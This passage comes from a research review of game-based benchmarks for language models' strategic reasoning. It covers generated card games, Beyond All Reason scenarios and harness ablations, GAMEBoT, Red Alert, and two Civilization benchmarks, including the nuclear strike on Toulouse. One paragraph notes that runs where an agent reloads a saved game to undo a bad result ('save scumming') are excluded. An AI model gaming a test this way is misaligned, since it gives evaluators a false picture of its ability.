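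The design of the test may explain why reasoning about the opponent didn't help. A model can learn almost nothing about its opponent from a single deal. There may also have been little to gain from adapting. The researchers estimated how much a player could gain by adapting to one of their simple programs, and the figure was close to zero in every game. Seeing an opponent's strategy did help, though, so such knowledge can be valuable if a model has some way of getting it.

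Agents that play the same opponents repeatedly have a chance to learn about them. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 100 hands of poker together. When the agents could save notes between hands, they recorded predictions about each other and departed more often from a standard cautious style. Agents without notes showed no sign of modelling their opponents, but the graders looked for such signs in the saved notes, so these agents had little chance to show any. Only 55% of the descriptions of opponents were correct, which is not significantly better than chance. The study therefore provides little evidence that agents with memory understand the opponents they write about.

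### Other games from the same engine

To test whether the ranking from 50 card games predicts how models do in other games, Shadarevian and colleagues compared it with results from ten new games made by the same generator, ten generated card games without betting, and six games of other kinds. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the models ranked in the same order as in the tournament, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

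| New test | Rank correlation with the tournament |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Card game with secret objectives | 0.88 |
| Card game about collecting sets from a market | 0.66 |
| Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden territory | 0.79 |
| Repeated competition between two sellers | 0.78 |
| Negotiation over a contract | 0.82 |
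| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

The researchers fixed their predictions for the ten fresh games before anyone played them, which makes that result especially convincing.

The competition between sellers and the negotiation are the furthest from poker, because both players can gain or lose together. The researchers still scored them by the difference between the two players' earnings, which gives a negotiator no credit for finding a deal that benefits both sides. In the negotiation, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with their own earnings, but only 0.54 with the total value of their deals to both sides. A company choosing an agent to negotiate with a long-term supplier might care more about the second figure.

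All of this transfer could reflect general ability. To check, the researchers adjusted for each model's score on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation between the tournament and the six games was still 0.90, but with only ten models, the interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so this check can't rule out a general talent for arithmetic or for following complicated instructions.

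Such a talent would help in all these tests, because the games share an engine and a similar style of rulebook. Rulebooks in the tournament ran from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and games with more possible situations had longer ones. Llama lost an extra 0.51 chips for each standard step up in the number of possible situations, but only 0.20 after controlling for rulebook length. Some of its apparent difficulty with complex games therefore probably came from reading long documents. Games built by another group that presents rules differently would test transfer better.

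Generated rules also offer less protection if models have trained on similar games. Li and colleagues already train models on 26 generated games and hundreds of their variants. If a developer did the same with a test's own generator, the resulting model could have trained extensively on games very similar to those in the test, without having seen the test games themselves.

### Errors in the rulebooks

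Even these small games contained artefacts. Shadarevian and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks were incomplete or wrong. Most of these left out a detail, such as whether the winner of an auction would see a random card. According to twelve, the cost of a secret action would come out of a player's chips at the end of the game, but the program deducted it at once and the opponent could see the smaller stack. An observant opponent could therefore work out what the action was, while a player who trusted the rulebook would think it was still secret.

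All twelve errors came from one shared sentence. Assembling games from modules carries this risk, but it also lets one correction fix every affected game.

Eight AI auditors and the researchers compared all 50 rulebooks with the program and found no errors in the program itself, but later automatic checks found one that had affected about 1% of matches. In one of these checks, which resembles Li and colleagues' method, a model from a different family rebuilds each game from its rulebook, and the researchers compare the two versions. This check caught 66 of the 68 harmful changes that the researchers planted in the program.

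The rule errors seem to have had little effect on the ranking. When the researchers replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, the models made the same decision 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% when they answered an identical prompt again. Both players also had the same flawed rulebook and took turns in each seat, so neither had an advantage.

These checks can find places where the program differs from the rulebook, but not rules that serve no purpose. The worthless peek in game 4643 would pass every check, because the program implements it exactly as the rulebook describes.

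## Small scenarios and full matches in one real-time strategy game

In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) built five short scenarios and four kinds of full match in one game, Beyond All Reason, and tested the same eight models on all of them. Researchers who want to know whether a small test predicts play in a large one usually have to change the game, the opponents and the harness together, but this study kept most of these fixed.

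Beyond All Reason is an open-source real-time strategy game, in which all players act at once instead of taking turns. Players extract metal, generate energy, build factories and send armies against their rivals. The game has 554 kinds of unit and building, compared with 96 in StarCraft II, the game researchers usually use for this work.

### What the engine does and what the model decides

The game engine carries out most of the small actions. Units find their own routes and fire at enemies within range, and builders work through a queue of orders. The model decides what to build and where, which units each factory produces, and where the army goes. The game pauses while the model generates its response, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a model plays under time pressure.

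At each decision, the model receives a map of the battlefield, up to four close-up pictures, and a text summary of its resources, units, construction work and visible enemies. Software chooses the close-ups, starting with places of recent fighting. In full matches, a "fog of war" hides everything the agent's side can't see. The model also has an encyclopedia of 177 units and buildings.

In a full match, the agent takes the place of one player, and the game's built-in AI, a conventional program, controls all the others at easy, normal or hard difficulty. The four kinds of match are a duel, two against two, three against four with the agent on the smaller side, and a free-for-all between four players. Kim and colleagues intend the team matches to test coordination with allies and the free-for-all to test which threat a player deals with first. These matches are small for the game, which can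 hold 100 players and whose largest map has sixteen times the area of the one used for duels.

### Five scenarios

Each scenario emphasises one of five demands from a published list of challenges in real-time strategy games. As a check, five experienced players tried every scenario without knowing its intended demand, then rated how much winning depended on each of the five, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (central).

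| Scenario | Task | Intended demand | Rating | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production race | Reach income targets within 10 minutes and, at higher levels, build certain units | Managing resources | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Multi-front defence | Protect five or six buildings for 30 seconds against staggered attacks | Reasoning about space and time | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Base assault | Destroy a building inside a fortified base within 10 minutes | Modelling the opponent | 4.2 | 3.2 |
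| Allied skirmish | Fight for 30 seconds beside a built-in ally | Collaboration | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Wave defence | Keep the commander unit alive for 30 seconds against waves of known composition | Planning against an adversary | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The intended demand received the highest rating in all 25 combinations of player and scenario, though it tied for highest in six. The players also gave other demands substantial ratings, such as 3.0 to 3.2 for resources, space and time, and planning in the base assault. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that the scenarios emphasise particular demands without isolating abilities, and that a failed assault doesn't prove a model is bad at modelling opponents.

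The scenarios also require less strategic reasoning, in this report's sense, than some of their labels suggest. In the base assault, the agent has to find out what defences the enemy has and where they are, but it can learn much of this by scouting, without considering what the enemy wants. In the wave defence, the instructions list what each wave will contain, so the agent has to prepare for the waves but doesn't have to predict them.

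The allied skirmish does require an agent to attend to another player's behaviour, but its scoring can distort strategy. A team's score is the average of its share of all damage dealt and its share of the total army strength maintained over the 30 seconds. A team with 60% of the damage and 45% of the strength scores 0.525 and wins. Because nothing after the 30 seconds counts, a reckless attack near the end can raise a team's score even if it would leave the army in a hopeless position.

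### What each half shows

The table compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with Grok 4.6 and with people who used the same interface. Each cell lists win rates from the easiest to the hardest level. The models played 30 games per level, and the people played ten.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full matches** | | | |
| Duel | 1.00, 0.43, 0.30 | 0.73, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
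| Two against two | 0.83, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.83, 0.10, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Three against four | 0.17, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.80 |
| Free-for-all | 0.20, 0.07, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 |
| **Scenarios** | | | |
| Production race | 0.93, 0.67, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.23 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 |
| Base assault | 0.90, 0.47, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.57, 0.30 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 |
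| Multi-front defence | 0.93, 0.60, 0.37 | 0.80, 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 |
| Allied skirmish | 1.00, 0.40, 0.13* | 0.47, 0.23, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Wave defence | 0.77, 0.43, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.10, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 |

\* The paper gives this figure as 0.23 in another table.

Someone who saw only the full matches would conclude that Gemini was the better player and have no reason to think Grok was better at anything, because Grok lost all 60 of its duels on the normal and hard settings. The full matches also provide little information about the weaker models. Seven of the eight lost every game of three against four, and a model with no wins in 30 games could still have a true win rate of up to about 8%.

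Grok won more games than Gemini at every level of the production race and the base assault. The lead at any one level is not convincing with only 30 games, but Grok led at all six levels and won 118 games out of 180 in total, compared with 101 for Gemini. In the other three scenarios, Grok won 61 games out of 270 and Gemini won 143. A company that chose a model by its production race results would pick the one that does worse in full duels.

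The scenarios predict full-match results much better as a group. Ranking the eight models by total wins in the scenarios gives almost the same order as ranking them by total wins in full matches (rank correlation 0.95). This is about as high as the correlation between the two sets of generated betting games in the previous section. The short scenarios would have been enough to show which models are stronger overall, though eight models are too few to put much weight on the exact correlation.

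The production race alone also has a correlation of 0.95 with the full matches, although it ranks Grok first. The correlations for the other four scenarios range from 0.66 to 0.80. The production race's high correlation is awkward for a test of strategic reasoning, because the players rated modelling the opponent at only 1.2 in that scenario. Much of the ranking in full matches may reflect how well a model can run an economy through this interface.

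The scenarios are less useful for predicting how often a model will win. Gemini won all 30 of its easiest allied skirmishes but only five of its 30 easiest three-against-four games. No scenario includes rivals who also fight each other, as the free-for-all does. Each scenario also gives the agent an immediate goal, whereas in a full match it has to decide when to stop expanding its economy and attack.

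Statistics from the full matches suggest that Grok has trouble turning a good economy into victory. In easy duels and two-against-two matches, it matched or exceeded Gemini in the share of resources it gathered and spent, the strength of its army and how much of the map it saw. But its units were less advanced on average, and it destroyed less. Kim and colleagues conjecture that winning also requires building stronger units and sending them into battle.

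They also conjecture that Grok is at least as good as Gemini at running an economy and scouting, but worse at handling forces once fighting starts. That fits the scenario results, but Gemini may instead be better at short, fully visible tasks. In the two scenarios where Grok leads, the model makes a decision every minute for up to ten minutes, with fog. In the three where Gemini leads, it makes one every three seconds for 30 seconds, without fog. Full matches count against this alternative explanation, because they have fog and one decision a minute, and Gemini still wins more of them.

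### More allies and more enemies

No model won more than 20% of its games at any level of the three-against-four or free-for-all matches, while people won at least 70%. People used the same interface as the models, so these matches can be won through it. The models' win rates are harder to interpret, because the same rate means different things in different kinds of match.

Four equally good players would each win a quarter of their free-for-alls. Gemini's win rate of 0.20 on the easy setting, with a 90% interval from 0.11 to 0.34, is therefore consistent with playing as well as the easy built-in AI. But Gemini beat that AI in all 30 easy duels, so it seems to lose much of its advantage when it faces three opponents. In the free-for-all and in three against four, every model's average army strength was less than half the other players' average.

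In team matches, the built-in allies can win games for a weak agent. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, lost all 30 of its duels on the normal setting but won six of its 30 two-against-two matches. A win in a team match is therefore weak evidence of coordination. A researcher could measure the agent's contribution by replacing it with another copy of the built-in AI and comparing the win rates.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the allied skirmish captures something relevant to coordination, because Gemini was the best or joint best at every level in both the skirmish and two-against-two matches. But Gemini was the best model in most settings, so this agreement isn't very informative. The results for lower-ranked models did not agree. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok each won 23 of their 90 skirmishes, but Luna won only seven of its 90 two-against-two matches and Grok won 28.

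### Removing parts of the harness

All of these results come from models using RTSGameAgent, a harness that Kim and colleagues wrote for the benchmark. It lets the model organise its army into groups and give each group a branching plan. For example, a group can advance to a meeting point, continue to the enemy base once all units have arrived, and retreat if its average health falls too low. The harness carries out each plan until the model's next decision.

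It also calls the model early in an emergency, such as when the commander loses half its health or the army suddenly shrinks by at least 30%. Between decisions, it logs events, which the model condenses into a running summary of the match.

Kim and colleagues tested how much these tools matter by removing them in duels between Gemini and the normal built-in AI. The last column shows the agent's share of all the destruction in the match, where 0.50 means it destroyed as much as its opponent.

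| Version of the harness | Win rate | Share of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Without early calls in emergencies | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Without memory | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Without pictures | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Without branching plans | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Without groups | 0.07 | 0.30 |

With about 30 matches per version, these rates correspond to 13 wins for the complete harness, ten without early calls, six without memory or pictures, four without branching plans and two without groups. The difference between 13 and ten could easily be due to chance, and even the effect of memory is uncertain. The effects of branching plans and groups are much clearer. Removing groups also removes the plans and early calls, which depend on them, so the lowest figure doesn't measure the value of groups alone.

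Gemini produced equally advanced units in every version, so the tools mainly affected how it used its army. A researcher who tested Gemini without the tools might have concluded that it barely understood strategy, although the model, the opponent and the game's rules did not change between versions.

The harness does not supply the strategy. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same tools and lost all 30 of its normal duels. When a model writes a branching plan, it chooses the destinations and the conditions for retreat itself. Without such a plan, it can't specify in advance how a group should respond to events before the next decision. Other tools, however, take over part of the task. When the harness calls the model because enemies have appeared, the model no longer has to notice the danger itself.

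Comparing harnesses shows how much they can change the ranking of models. Kim and colleagues adapted three harnesses written for StarCraft II. In CoS, the model chooses what to build, but a script sends the whole army to attack after 20 minutes. LLM-PySC2 has no memory and divides the work between several model calls, each with its own role. SwarmBrain uses one call to set the strategy and another to turn it into orders, and a simple rule makes damaged units retreat. The table gives win rates in easy duels.

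| Harness | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| LLM-PySC2 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| SwarmBrain | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| RTSGameAgent | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Gemini's win rate ranges from 0.17 to 1.00 depending on the harness. With RTSGameAgent as the harness, win rates vary almost as much across models, from 0.20 for Luna to 1.00 for Gemini. GLM looks far better than Terra with SwarmBrain, but the two are close with RTSGameAgent. Kim and colleagues adapted the older harnesses to a game those harnesses weren't designed for, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The table is therefore better evidence that harnesses matter than that RTSGameAgent is the best one.

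Researchers can run the same kind of test in simpler games. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six popular video games and a harness whose perception, memory and reasoning modules can each be switched on or off.

### Checking the steps before a move

Removing a tool shows whether it helps, but not what the model got wrong. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes by asking models questions with known answers before each move. All 17 models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are only of historical interest.

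The benchmark has eight games, including Othello, poker, Pong and a negotiation. Each has two or three subproblems that a program can solve exactly. In Surround, where two players steer growing lines and try not to crash, the model has to read the squares next to its position, list the safe moves, and check whether each leads to a path of at least ten empty squares. Lin and colleagues scored these answers from 0 to 1 and the results of the games from −1 to 1.

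On average, models with better answers won more. The exceptions are more informative:

- **Pong.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of any model on the subproblems (0.97) but only 0.12 for its results. It predicted the ball's position correctly and then insisted on centring the paddle on it, despite an instruction to hit the ball with the paddle's corner. The game skips frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle wobbled around the right spot and occasionally missed.
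- **Poker.** Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.47 on the subproblems and −0.23 for its results. It sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips. A single misreading can cost far more than many correct answers earn.
- **Connect Four.** GPT-4o scored only 0.18 on the subproblems but 0.45 for its results, the best of any model. Its opponents were other language models, which also did badly on the subproblems, so it could win without playing well.

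A win rate alone would not show any of this. But the subproblems mostly test whether a model can read a position and work out simple consequences. A model could answer all three questions in Surround without considering what its opponent will do next.

The questions also change how the model plays. Lin and colleagues prompt the model with strategies from guides for human players and tell it to solve the subproblems before it moves. A copy of GPT-4o with these prompts won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe against a copy that simply chose moves. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model plays without this coaching.

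The method also needs a program that can determine the right answers, which limits its use in a game as large as Beyond All Reason. A program can check a model's calculation of when it will have enough resources for a factory, but it can't determine for certain whether the model should build the factory or attack. For such decisions, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much an army destroys.

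### Changing the opponent and giving orders

Kim and colleagues' tests never vary the built-in opponent's style while keeping its strength the same, so a model could win by following one good plan every time, without responding to its opponent. *From Winning to Understanding* (Jiacheng Li, Jiahui Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark based on the real-time strategy game Red Alert.

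The models act as commanders in 30-minute matches. They issue a limited number of high-level orders, which software carries out in the same way for every model. The benchmark varies the rules and the style of the built-in opponents, and also has models play against each other. During matches it records economic growth and spending, combat losses and how much of the map a player can see. None of the six models tested was best at everything.

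Changing the opponent tests strategic reasoning more directly than dividing a match into scenarios. But if a model beats a cautious opponent and loses to an aggressive one, it may have failed to adapt, or the aggressive opponent may just be stronger. Comparing the model's decisions in the two matches would help show which explanation is right.

*From Winning to Understanding* also tests whether models can follow a person's tactical instructions, such as surrounding the enemy or keeping fragile units at the back. The researchers treat this as a measure of how well people can steer a model, but it could also help explain defeats. If a model never surrounds the enemy on its own but does so successfully when told to, it probably has trouble choosing the manoeuvre rather than carrying it out. Kim and colleagues could try this with Grok by telling it, in a full duel, to build more advanced units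 and attack with them. If Grok then started to beat the normal built-in AI, its economy and army control would already have been good enough.

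## Full games of Civilization

Unlike a match of Beyond All Reason, which a player wins by destroying the other side, a game of Civilization can be won without fighting. In Civilization VI, a player can win through science, culture, conquest, religion or diplomacy, or by having the highest score when the turns run out. Players have to decide which victory to aim for while watching several rivals who may be aiming for different ones. Games can last more than 300 turns, and early choices, such as where to found cities, limit players' options much later.

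Two separate groups published benchmarks called *CivBench* in 2026. Chen, Cheng and colleagues used Civilization V, while Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues used Civilization VI.

| | Civilization V | Civilization VI |
|---|---|---|
| What the model controls | Broad strategy, which game software carries out | Every unit, city and deal |
| Rivals | Other language models and the built-in AI | The built-in AI |
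| Games with language models | 307 | 23 |
| Main measurements | Estimated chance of winning on each turn | How often the agent checks on rivals and carries out its own plans |

### Estimating who is winning

Chen and colleagues' games had eight players, so each game produced one winner and seven losers. A player who came within a turn of winning and one whose empire collapsed early both count as losers. The in-game score is a poor substitute for the result, because players who win by any route other than conquest often don't lead on score.

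The researchers therefore trained programs to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game on a single turn. They recorded 23 facts about every player, such as cities, gold income, military strength and votes in the World Congress, a council that decides on resolutions. The programs learned from a collection of 551 finished games, including 244 in which no language model played. The researchers tried seven programs and chose a neural network that compares all the players at once.

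They then averaged each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and divided the result by that of the game's strongest player. Suppose there are only three estimates, taken a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the end. The strongest player's chances are 20%, 30% and 60%, and a rival's are 30%, 30% and 10%. Weighting by the share of the game played gives the strongest player

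0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 60 = 80,

and the rival

0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 10 = 32.5.

The rival's standing is 32.5 / 80, or about 0.41. A simple record of wins and losses would give it 0. After correcting for the strengths of different civilizations, the researchers converted these standings into chess-style ratings, with the built-in AI at 1,500.

They checked the estimates in three ways:

- **Predictive validity** concerns whether the estimates predict winners. Given one position from an eventual winner and one from a loser, the chosen network ranked the winner's higher 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an estimate based on the game's own score. Its errors shrank as games progressed. When the researchers separated games with and without language models for training and testing, the figure fell only to 84.4%.
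- **Construct validity** concerns whether an estimator relies on things that plausibly matter. In the simplest estimator, falling behind in technology or social policies lowered a player's chances, as one would expect. But facts about war had little effect on the chosen network, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the game's score already reflects military advantage, and that a single turn can't show whether a campaign is gaining momentum.
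- **Convergent validity** concerns whether different estimators agree. The ratings they produced had an average rank correlation of 0.925. This is the weakest of the three checks, because the estimators learned from the same games and could share the same blind spots.

All three checks test how well the estimates describe a player's position, not whether the player's decisions were good. In 146 of the 551 games, the eventual winner did not have the highest standing over the whole game. The researchers adjusted the standings to put the winner first, but the top ten places in the overall ranking were the same without this adjustment. Even so, a player who prepares a late science victory may play very well yet have a low estimated chance of winning for most of the game. Turn-by-turn scoring gives much more information about each game, but it favours players whose positions resemble those of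 past winners.

### Choosing a strategy that software carries out

The Civilization V benchmark runs on Vox Deorum, a system that Chen, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Vox Deorum* (2025) with a study of 2,327 games. Each turn, the model receives a written report and chooses a type of victory to pursue, the next technology and the next social policy. It can also adjust 34 weights, such as those for attack, expansion and gold, and set its attitude towards each rival from −100 to 100. The built-in AI then moves the armies and runs the cities. This AI comes from Vox Populi, a modification of the game that volunteers have developed for more than a decade.

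Amato and Shani's 2010 program for Civilization IV divided the work similarly. It learned to choose between four styles of play while a scripted controller did the rest, according to *Terra Nova* (2025), which describes another environment based on Civilization V.

Delegation changes what the benchmark tests, because a model can't lose by forgetting to move a settler, and it can't make up for a bad strategy by fighting a battle well. It can decide to treat France as an enemy but can't choose which French city to attack. It also has to guess what the weights do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what an attack weight of 75 means. A model that loses a war may therefore have chosen the wrong war or misunderstood the controls.

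Because the built-in AI handles so much of the play, the researchers tested how well a player would do with almost no strategy. Their "null agent" picks technologies and policies at random and leaves the other settings at their defaults. It was rated 1,339, which is 161 points below the full built-in AI. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the built-in AI would come out ahead in about 72% of comparisons. The null agent would come out ahead in the other 28%, largely because software moves its units competently.

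Every language model beat the null agent, but none consistently beat the built-in AI. Their ratings also depended on whether they read the full report or had a weaker model summarise the news about cities, armies and events. In the second version, they could tell the weaker model what to focus on.

| Model | Rating with the full report | Rating with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,436 | 1,503 |
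| Qwen 3.5 | 1,421 | 1,496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,497 | 1,398 |

Sonnet was the best of these three models with the full report and the worst with summaries. As in Beyond All Reason, the harness can change which model looks better. However, Sonnet played only 28 games with each version, so its ratings may not have stabilised.

A model that reasons about its rivals should choose a victory that suits the game it is in. Sonnet aimed for science for 65% of the game with the full report and 78% with summaries. Two versions of Sonnet often played in the same game and reduced each other's chances by competing for the same victory. MiniMax M2.5 usually aimed for culture, but with the full report it had its highest rating in the 15 games where diplomacy was its main aim. (The paper gives that rating as 1,713 in one place and 1,659.7 in another.) MiniMax may have misjudged its strengths, or it may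 have turned to diplomacy mainly in games where that was already going well, in which case aiming for it more often wouldn't help.

Most models changed their target two to six times a game, compared with almost 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually did so when their estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the average in an eight-player game. Chen and colleagues call this reactive, but it could be good judgement, since a player who is winning has less reason to change course. To find out, researchers would have to give different models the same position and compare what they do, which Chen and colleagues suggest doing by replaying saved games.

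### What the agent has to ask for

The Civilization VI benchmark grew out of Wilkinson's dissatisfaction with quizzes (*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, 2026). Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments, had written 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government. GPT-5 answered 99.26% of them correctly, and he concluded that he had measured recall. He wanted to see whether a model could sustain a plan over hundreds of decisions and notice when the world had changed.

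He connected models to the game with 76 tools, which are commands that a model can call. Twenty-seven retrieve information, and most of the others act on the game, for example by moving a unit, setting a city's production or proposing a trade. A fixed program, not another language model, turns the state of the game into text. A request for an overview returns a few lines with the turn, income, current research and number of cities. The agent can call a separate tool to list its units and nearby threats, such as an enemy soldier two tiles from a city.

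The text also contains some analysis: estimates of the damage from an attack, suggested sites for new cities and assessments of whether each type of victory is still feasible. An agent that picks a good site may therefore have chosen it from a short list.

Wilkinson calls the main difficulty the "sensorium effect". A person looking at the screen takes in the map, notifications and moving armies without trying, while an agent has to decide to ask for this information. In one of his games, the agent played India and built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, although the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

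According to Glama's directory page for the *civ6-mcp* tools, ending a turn gives the agent a report of damaged units, completed production and threats near its cities. The agent has to request a rival's progress towards victory separately. This makes nearby dangers easier to notice than distant, slow-building ones, an imbalance that comes partly from the harness. Leaving rivals' progress out of the report is appropriate if the simulation represents an office where nobody looks at a figure unless someone requests it, but it is an artefact if the simulation represents a government whose officials report any worrying trend.

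### Checking on rivals and keeping to plans

Andrews and colleagues measured each agent's proactive monitoring rate, which is the share of its calls that check on the wider strategic situation, such as rivals' progress or diplomacy. Excluding routine calls like ending a turn, the rate ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the models. More monitoring isn't always better, so comparing the agents' behaviour with their instructions is more informative. Every agent had the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which advised it to check progress towards all six types of victory every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns.

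The agents lost 20 of their 23 games. In every loss, a check would have revealed a rival's threat to win at least 20 turns before the end, but the agents checked during the last 20 turns in only 12 of the 20 losses (60%). This is about what one would expect from agents that check rarely and no more often near the end. An agent that checks every 30 turns has about a 67% chance of checking in any given stretch of 20 turns, and one that checks every 75 turns has about a 27% chance.

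In the other 12 losses, the agent checked but still lost. It may have responded badly, or 20 turns may have been too few to stop a victory that had been building for a hundred. The researchers don't claim that more checking would have prevented any of the defeats.

Their second measure is how often the agents carried out their own plans. The agents kept a diary in which they were asked to write concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted 142 commitments from a selection of entries and judged whether the agent carried out each one within ten turns. Each commitment counts as 1 if the agent carried it out, 0.5 if it did so partly and 0 otherwise, and the agent's score is the average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8%. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92.

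Agents failed to keep commitments such as "Check victory progress". Doubling the window to 20 turns raised the combined score only from 57.7% to 63.4%, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the failures. But the score treats a plan that the agent sensibly dropped the same as one it forgot. An agent that ignored its neighbours and completed every item on its list would score 100%, while one that planned to found a city but built soldiers because a neighbour attacked would lose marks, even though changing plans in response to others is part of strategic reasoning.

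Andrews and colleagues call the 23 games a pilot and don't rank the models. They counted a run only if it used the fixed scenario, playbook and harness, reached a proper end and left complete records. The dataset's Hugging Face page also lists "save scumming", or reloading a saved game to undo a bad result, as a reason to exclude a run. The tools allow this, but a test of how well an agent plans under uncertainty has to exclude such runs, because an agent that can retry a battle until it wins faces no uncertainty.

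| Model | Games on the ordinary map | Wins | Games limited to military victory | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

All three wins came through science. The final scores, numbers of cities and incomes varied as much between games by the same model as between models. The Civilization V study suggests that results from six or eight games can be misleading. With the full report, Qwen 3.5's rating fell from about 1,550 after its first few games to about 1,425 after 50 to 60.

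Each additional game takes two to eight hours and costs $31 to $229. Reliably distinguishing a model that wins 10% of its games from one that wins 30% would take about 60 games per model and cost roughly $3,700 to $27,500 in total. The benchmark has no equivalent of the null agent, so nobody knows how often a simple script with the same tools would win. Since nobody can calculate the best move in Civilization, researchers can't score individual decisions as Shadarevian and colleagues did in the card games they solved.

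### The destruction of Toulouse

The account of this project's best-known game comes from Wilkinson, who built the tools, and the game was not a controlled experiment. He writes that by the middle of the game his agent had a dominant trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Over about a hundred turns, French culture had spread to every city on the map. By the time the agent recognised the danger, no peaceful response would work. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France then won through diplomacy.

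The agent seems to have missed France's cultural progress for a hundred turns through inattention, since one call in the published benchmark shows every rival's progress towards each type of victory. It could also have ignored France deliberately. An agent that expects to win in 40 turns, and a rival to win in 60, can reasonably concentrate on its own victory. A record of the calls would help show whether the agent never checked France's progress or checked it and misjudged who would finish first.

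Knowledge of the rules matters too. In Civilization VI, a player wins through culture by attracting more visiting tourists than any rival has domestic tourists. Tourists accumulate over the whole game, so a late response can't undo the early growth. Trade routes and open borders also help a civilization attract tourists, so the agent's friendly relations may have helped France. An agent that didn't know this rule would have had no reason to suspect the problem, even if it reasoned well about rivals in general.

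The peaceful responses failed at least partly because the tools did not work. Wilkinson writes that every counter the agent tried was broken. The nuclear strike is therefore weak evidence that the agent preferred force. It did require the agent to carry out a long plan, because nuclear weapons need research, materials and production.

However well the plan went, blocking France's cultural victory could help the agent only until France won by another route. For example, if France were 10 turns from winning through culture and 12 turns from winning through diplomacy, delaying its culture by 30 turns would gain the agent only two turns. The agent had been close to a diplomatic victory itself, so it probably knew that this route existed. It may not have checked France's diplomatic progress, it may have known and focused on culture anyway, or it may have misunderstood how players earn diplomatic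 points.

Researchers could test these explanations by reloading the game from shortly before the strike. They could repair the broken tools in one copy, add a report on France's progress towards each type of victory in another, and add an explanation of the diplomatic rules in a third. If the report alone led the agent to oppose France in the World Congress, the agent had probably overlooked France's progress in the original game. If the agent still bombed Toulouse with all three changes together, poor strategy would be the most likely explanation. Each version would need several runs, because a model may choose differently from the same position.

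A payoff table could hardly have produced this game. The threat grew slowly, in a part of the game the agent wasn't monitoring, while the agent was occupied with its own plans. But the defeat also depended on a rule with no clear counterpart outside the game, that a player loses as soon as a rival has collected enough diplomatic points. Wilkinson compares Civilization to government, where decisions can have consequences decades later. An agent's habit of not checking slow trends could matter to a government it advised, but its failure to count French points is only weak evidence of how it would give that advice.

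### Testing for recall of a familiar game

*GameBench* avoided games with published strategy guides. Andrews and colleagues note that models' training data includes a decade of guides and forum posts about Civilization VI, but they see this partly as an advantage. If a model already knows how to win, researchers can use its failures to study the gap between knowing how to win and doing it. *CivRealm* (2024), which introduced an environment based on the open-source game Freeciv, likewise treats a language model's knowledge of history, war and politics as making it more like a human player.

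This argument works better for defeats than for victories, and even then researchers need to check that the model knows the relevant rule. The three science wins could have come from following a standard strategy. Events differ in each game, so an agent can't replay remembered moves, but much of the advice in guides applies to most maps. The playbook adds similar advice, such as having four or five cities by turn 100. Three of the four models averaged at least four.

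Changing the rules would help separate recall from reasoning. The simplest change is to switch off one type of victory and tell the agent. An agent that understands the change should stop pursuing that victory and stop spending resources to block rivals from achieving it. This would be easy to observe in the Civilization V benchmark, because the model's output includes which victory it is pursuing.

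A researcher could also keep the familiar building names but change what the buildings do, for example by making libraries produce culture and monuments produce science. An agent that relies on guides would keep building libraries to speed up its research, while one that reads the new rules would build monuments. To check whether the extra reading caused any drop in performance, the researcher should give another group of agents an equally long rule change that doesn't affect the best plan.

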